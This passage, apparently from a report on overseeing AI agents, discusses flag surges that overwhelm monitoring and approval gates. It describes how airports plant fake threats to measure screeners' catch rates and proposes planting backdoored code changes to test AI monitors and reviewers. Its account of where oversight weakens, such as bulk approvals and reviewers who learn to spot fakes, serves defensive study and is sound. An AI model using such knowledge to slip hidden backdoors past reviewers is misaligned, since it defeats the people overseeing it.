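Monitoring and approval gates can both break down when flags surge. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident with 5,000 flags, which would take nearly two years to clear at 50 reviews a week, although staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. At a gate, the same surge would leave thousands of actions waiting, as when the New York Stock Exchange had 1,682 stocks to open by hand. The people waiting would have a strong reason to ask for approval in bulk.

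### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Few organisations know their approvers' catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for warning signs, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs can reveal a problem but not measure it, and review times may also fall because reviewers have become faster with experience.

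Airports measure the catch rate more directly. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, this also gives screeners regular feedback and lets them see threats more often. Screeners at the European airport they studied caught 88% of the planted images. At many airports, EU rules require low-scoring screeners to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

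The test works only if the planted threats look real, because screeners who learn to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and the ratings imply that about 34% of the airport's planted images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag.

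The testing programme also needs checking. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that nearly 14% of airports submitted no planted-image results in 2013. The Transportation Security Administration had turned the tests off on some new X-ray machines because of software problems. The agency also tested screeners by having people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. When an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than when local officials ran them. One likely reason is that local officials had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

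Good Morning America reports that in undercover tests revealed in 2015, US airport security failed to stop weapons or explosives 95% of the time. Undercover tests challenge the whole checkpoint, including body searches and equipment, so this figure isn't comparable with the European airport's 88% on planted images, which measures only one part of a security system.

Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for companies that develop AI. The company would plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and measure how many got past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. They say that no company has published a comparable test of the people who review what its monitoring software flags. (Anthropic's trial involved hired testers, not its own reviewers.)

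Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest testing bank staff with deliberately wrong proposals, which software blocks before they can take effect. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. They also want safeguards against using the results to punish staff. An employee who fears punishment for missing a planted error could refuse anything slightly unfamiliar, so the bank should also measure false alarms.

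A reliable estimate of a reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If the reviewer catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. A company could plant 200 errors within a few months at two or three a day.

Someone has to thoroughly examine a random sample of ordinary actions, including those that nobody escalated, to estimate the base rate of harmful actions, because planted errors can't provide that estimate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful actions, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that harmful actions don't occur.
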